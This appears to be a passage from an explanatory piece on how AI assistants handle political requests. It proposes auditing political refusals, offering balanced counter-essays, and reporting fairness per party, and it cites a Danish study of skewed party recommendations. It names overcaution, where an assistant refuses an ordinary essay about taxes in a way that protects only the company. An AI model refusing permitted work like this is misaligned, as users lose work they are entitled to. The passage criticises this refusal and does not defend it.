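To keep refusals rare, developers could review a sample of political refusals and ask whom each one protected. For example, refusing to write 10,000 targeted messages protects the recipients, while refusing to write an essay about taxes seems to protect only the company.

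The advice to offer balance first applies to open questions. Someone who asks for an essay in favour of the tax cut should get that essay, and the assistant could add a sentence offering to write the opposing one. Users could then check the mirror request for themselves. Based on the earlier calculation, this would probably reassure a suspicious user far more than a claim of neutrality. Nobody has tested such an offer, but a company could show it to a random half of users who request political essays and ask both halves which side they think the assistant favours.

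Results from such tests should be reported separately for each party. If 80 percent of Democrats and 40 percent of Republicans call an assistant fair, the average is 60 percent. A version that 58 percent of each party called fair would have a lower average, but a company that wants people of different politics to trust its assistant should probably choose that version. Dividing people into two groups won't be enough everywhere. In the Danish study, the models recommended Liberal Alliance too often, and some never put Venstre first. Both parties are on the right, so a test that sorted Danes only into left and right could have missed the problem.
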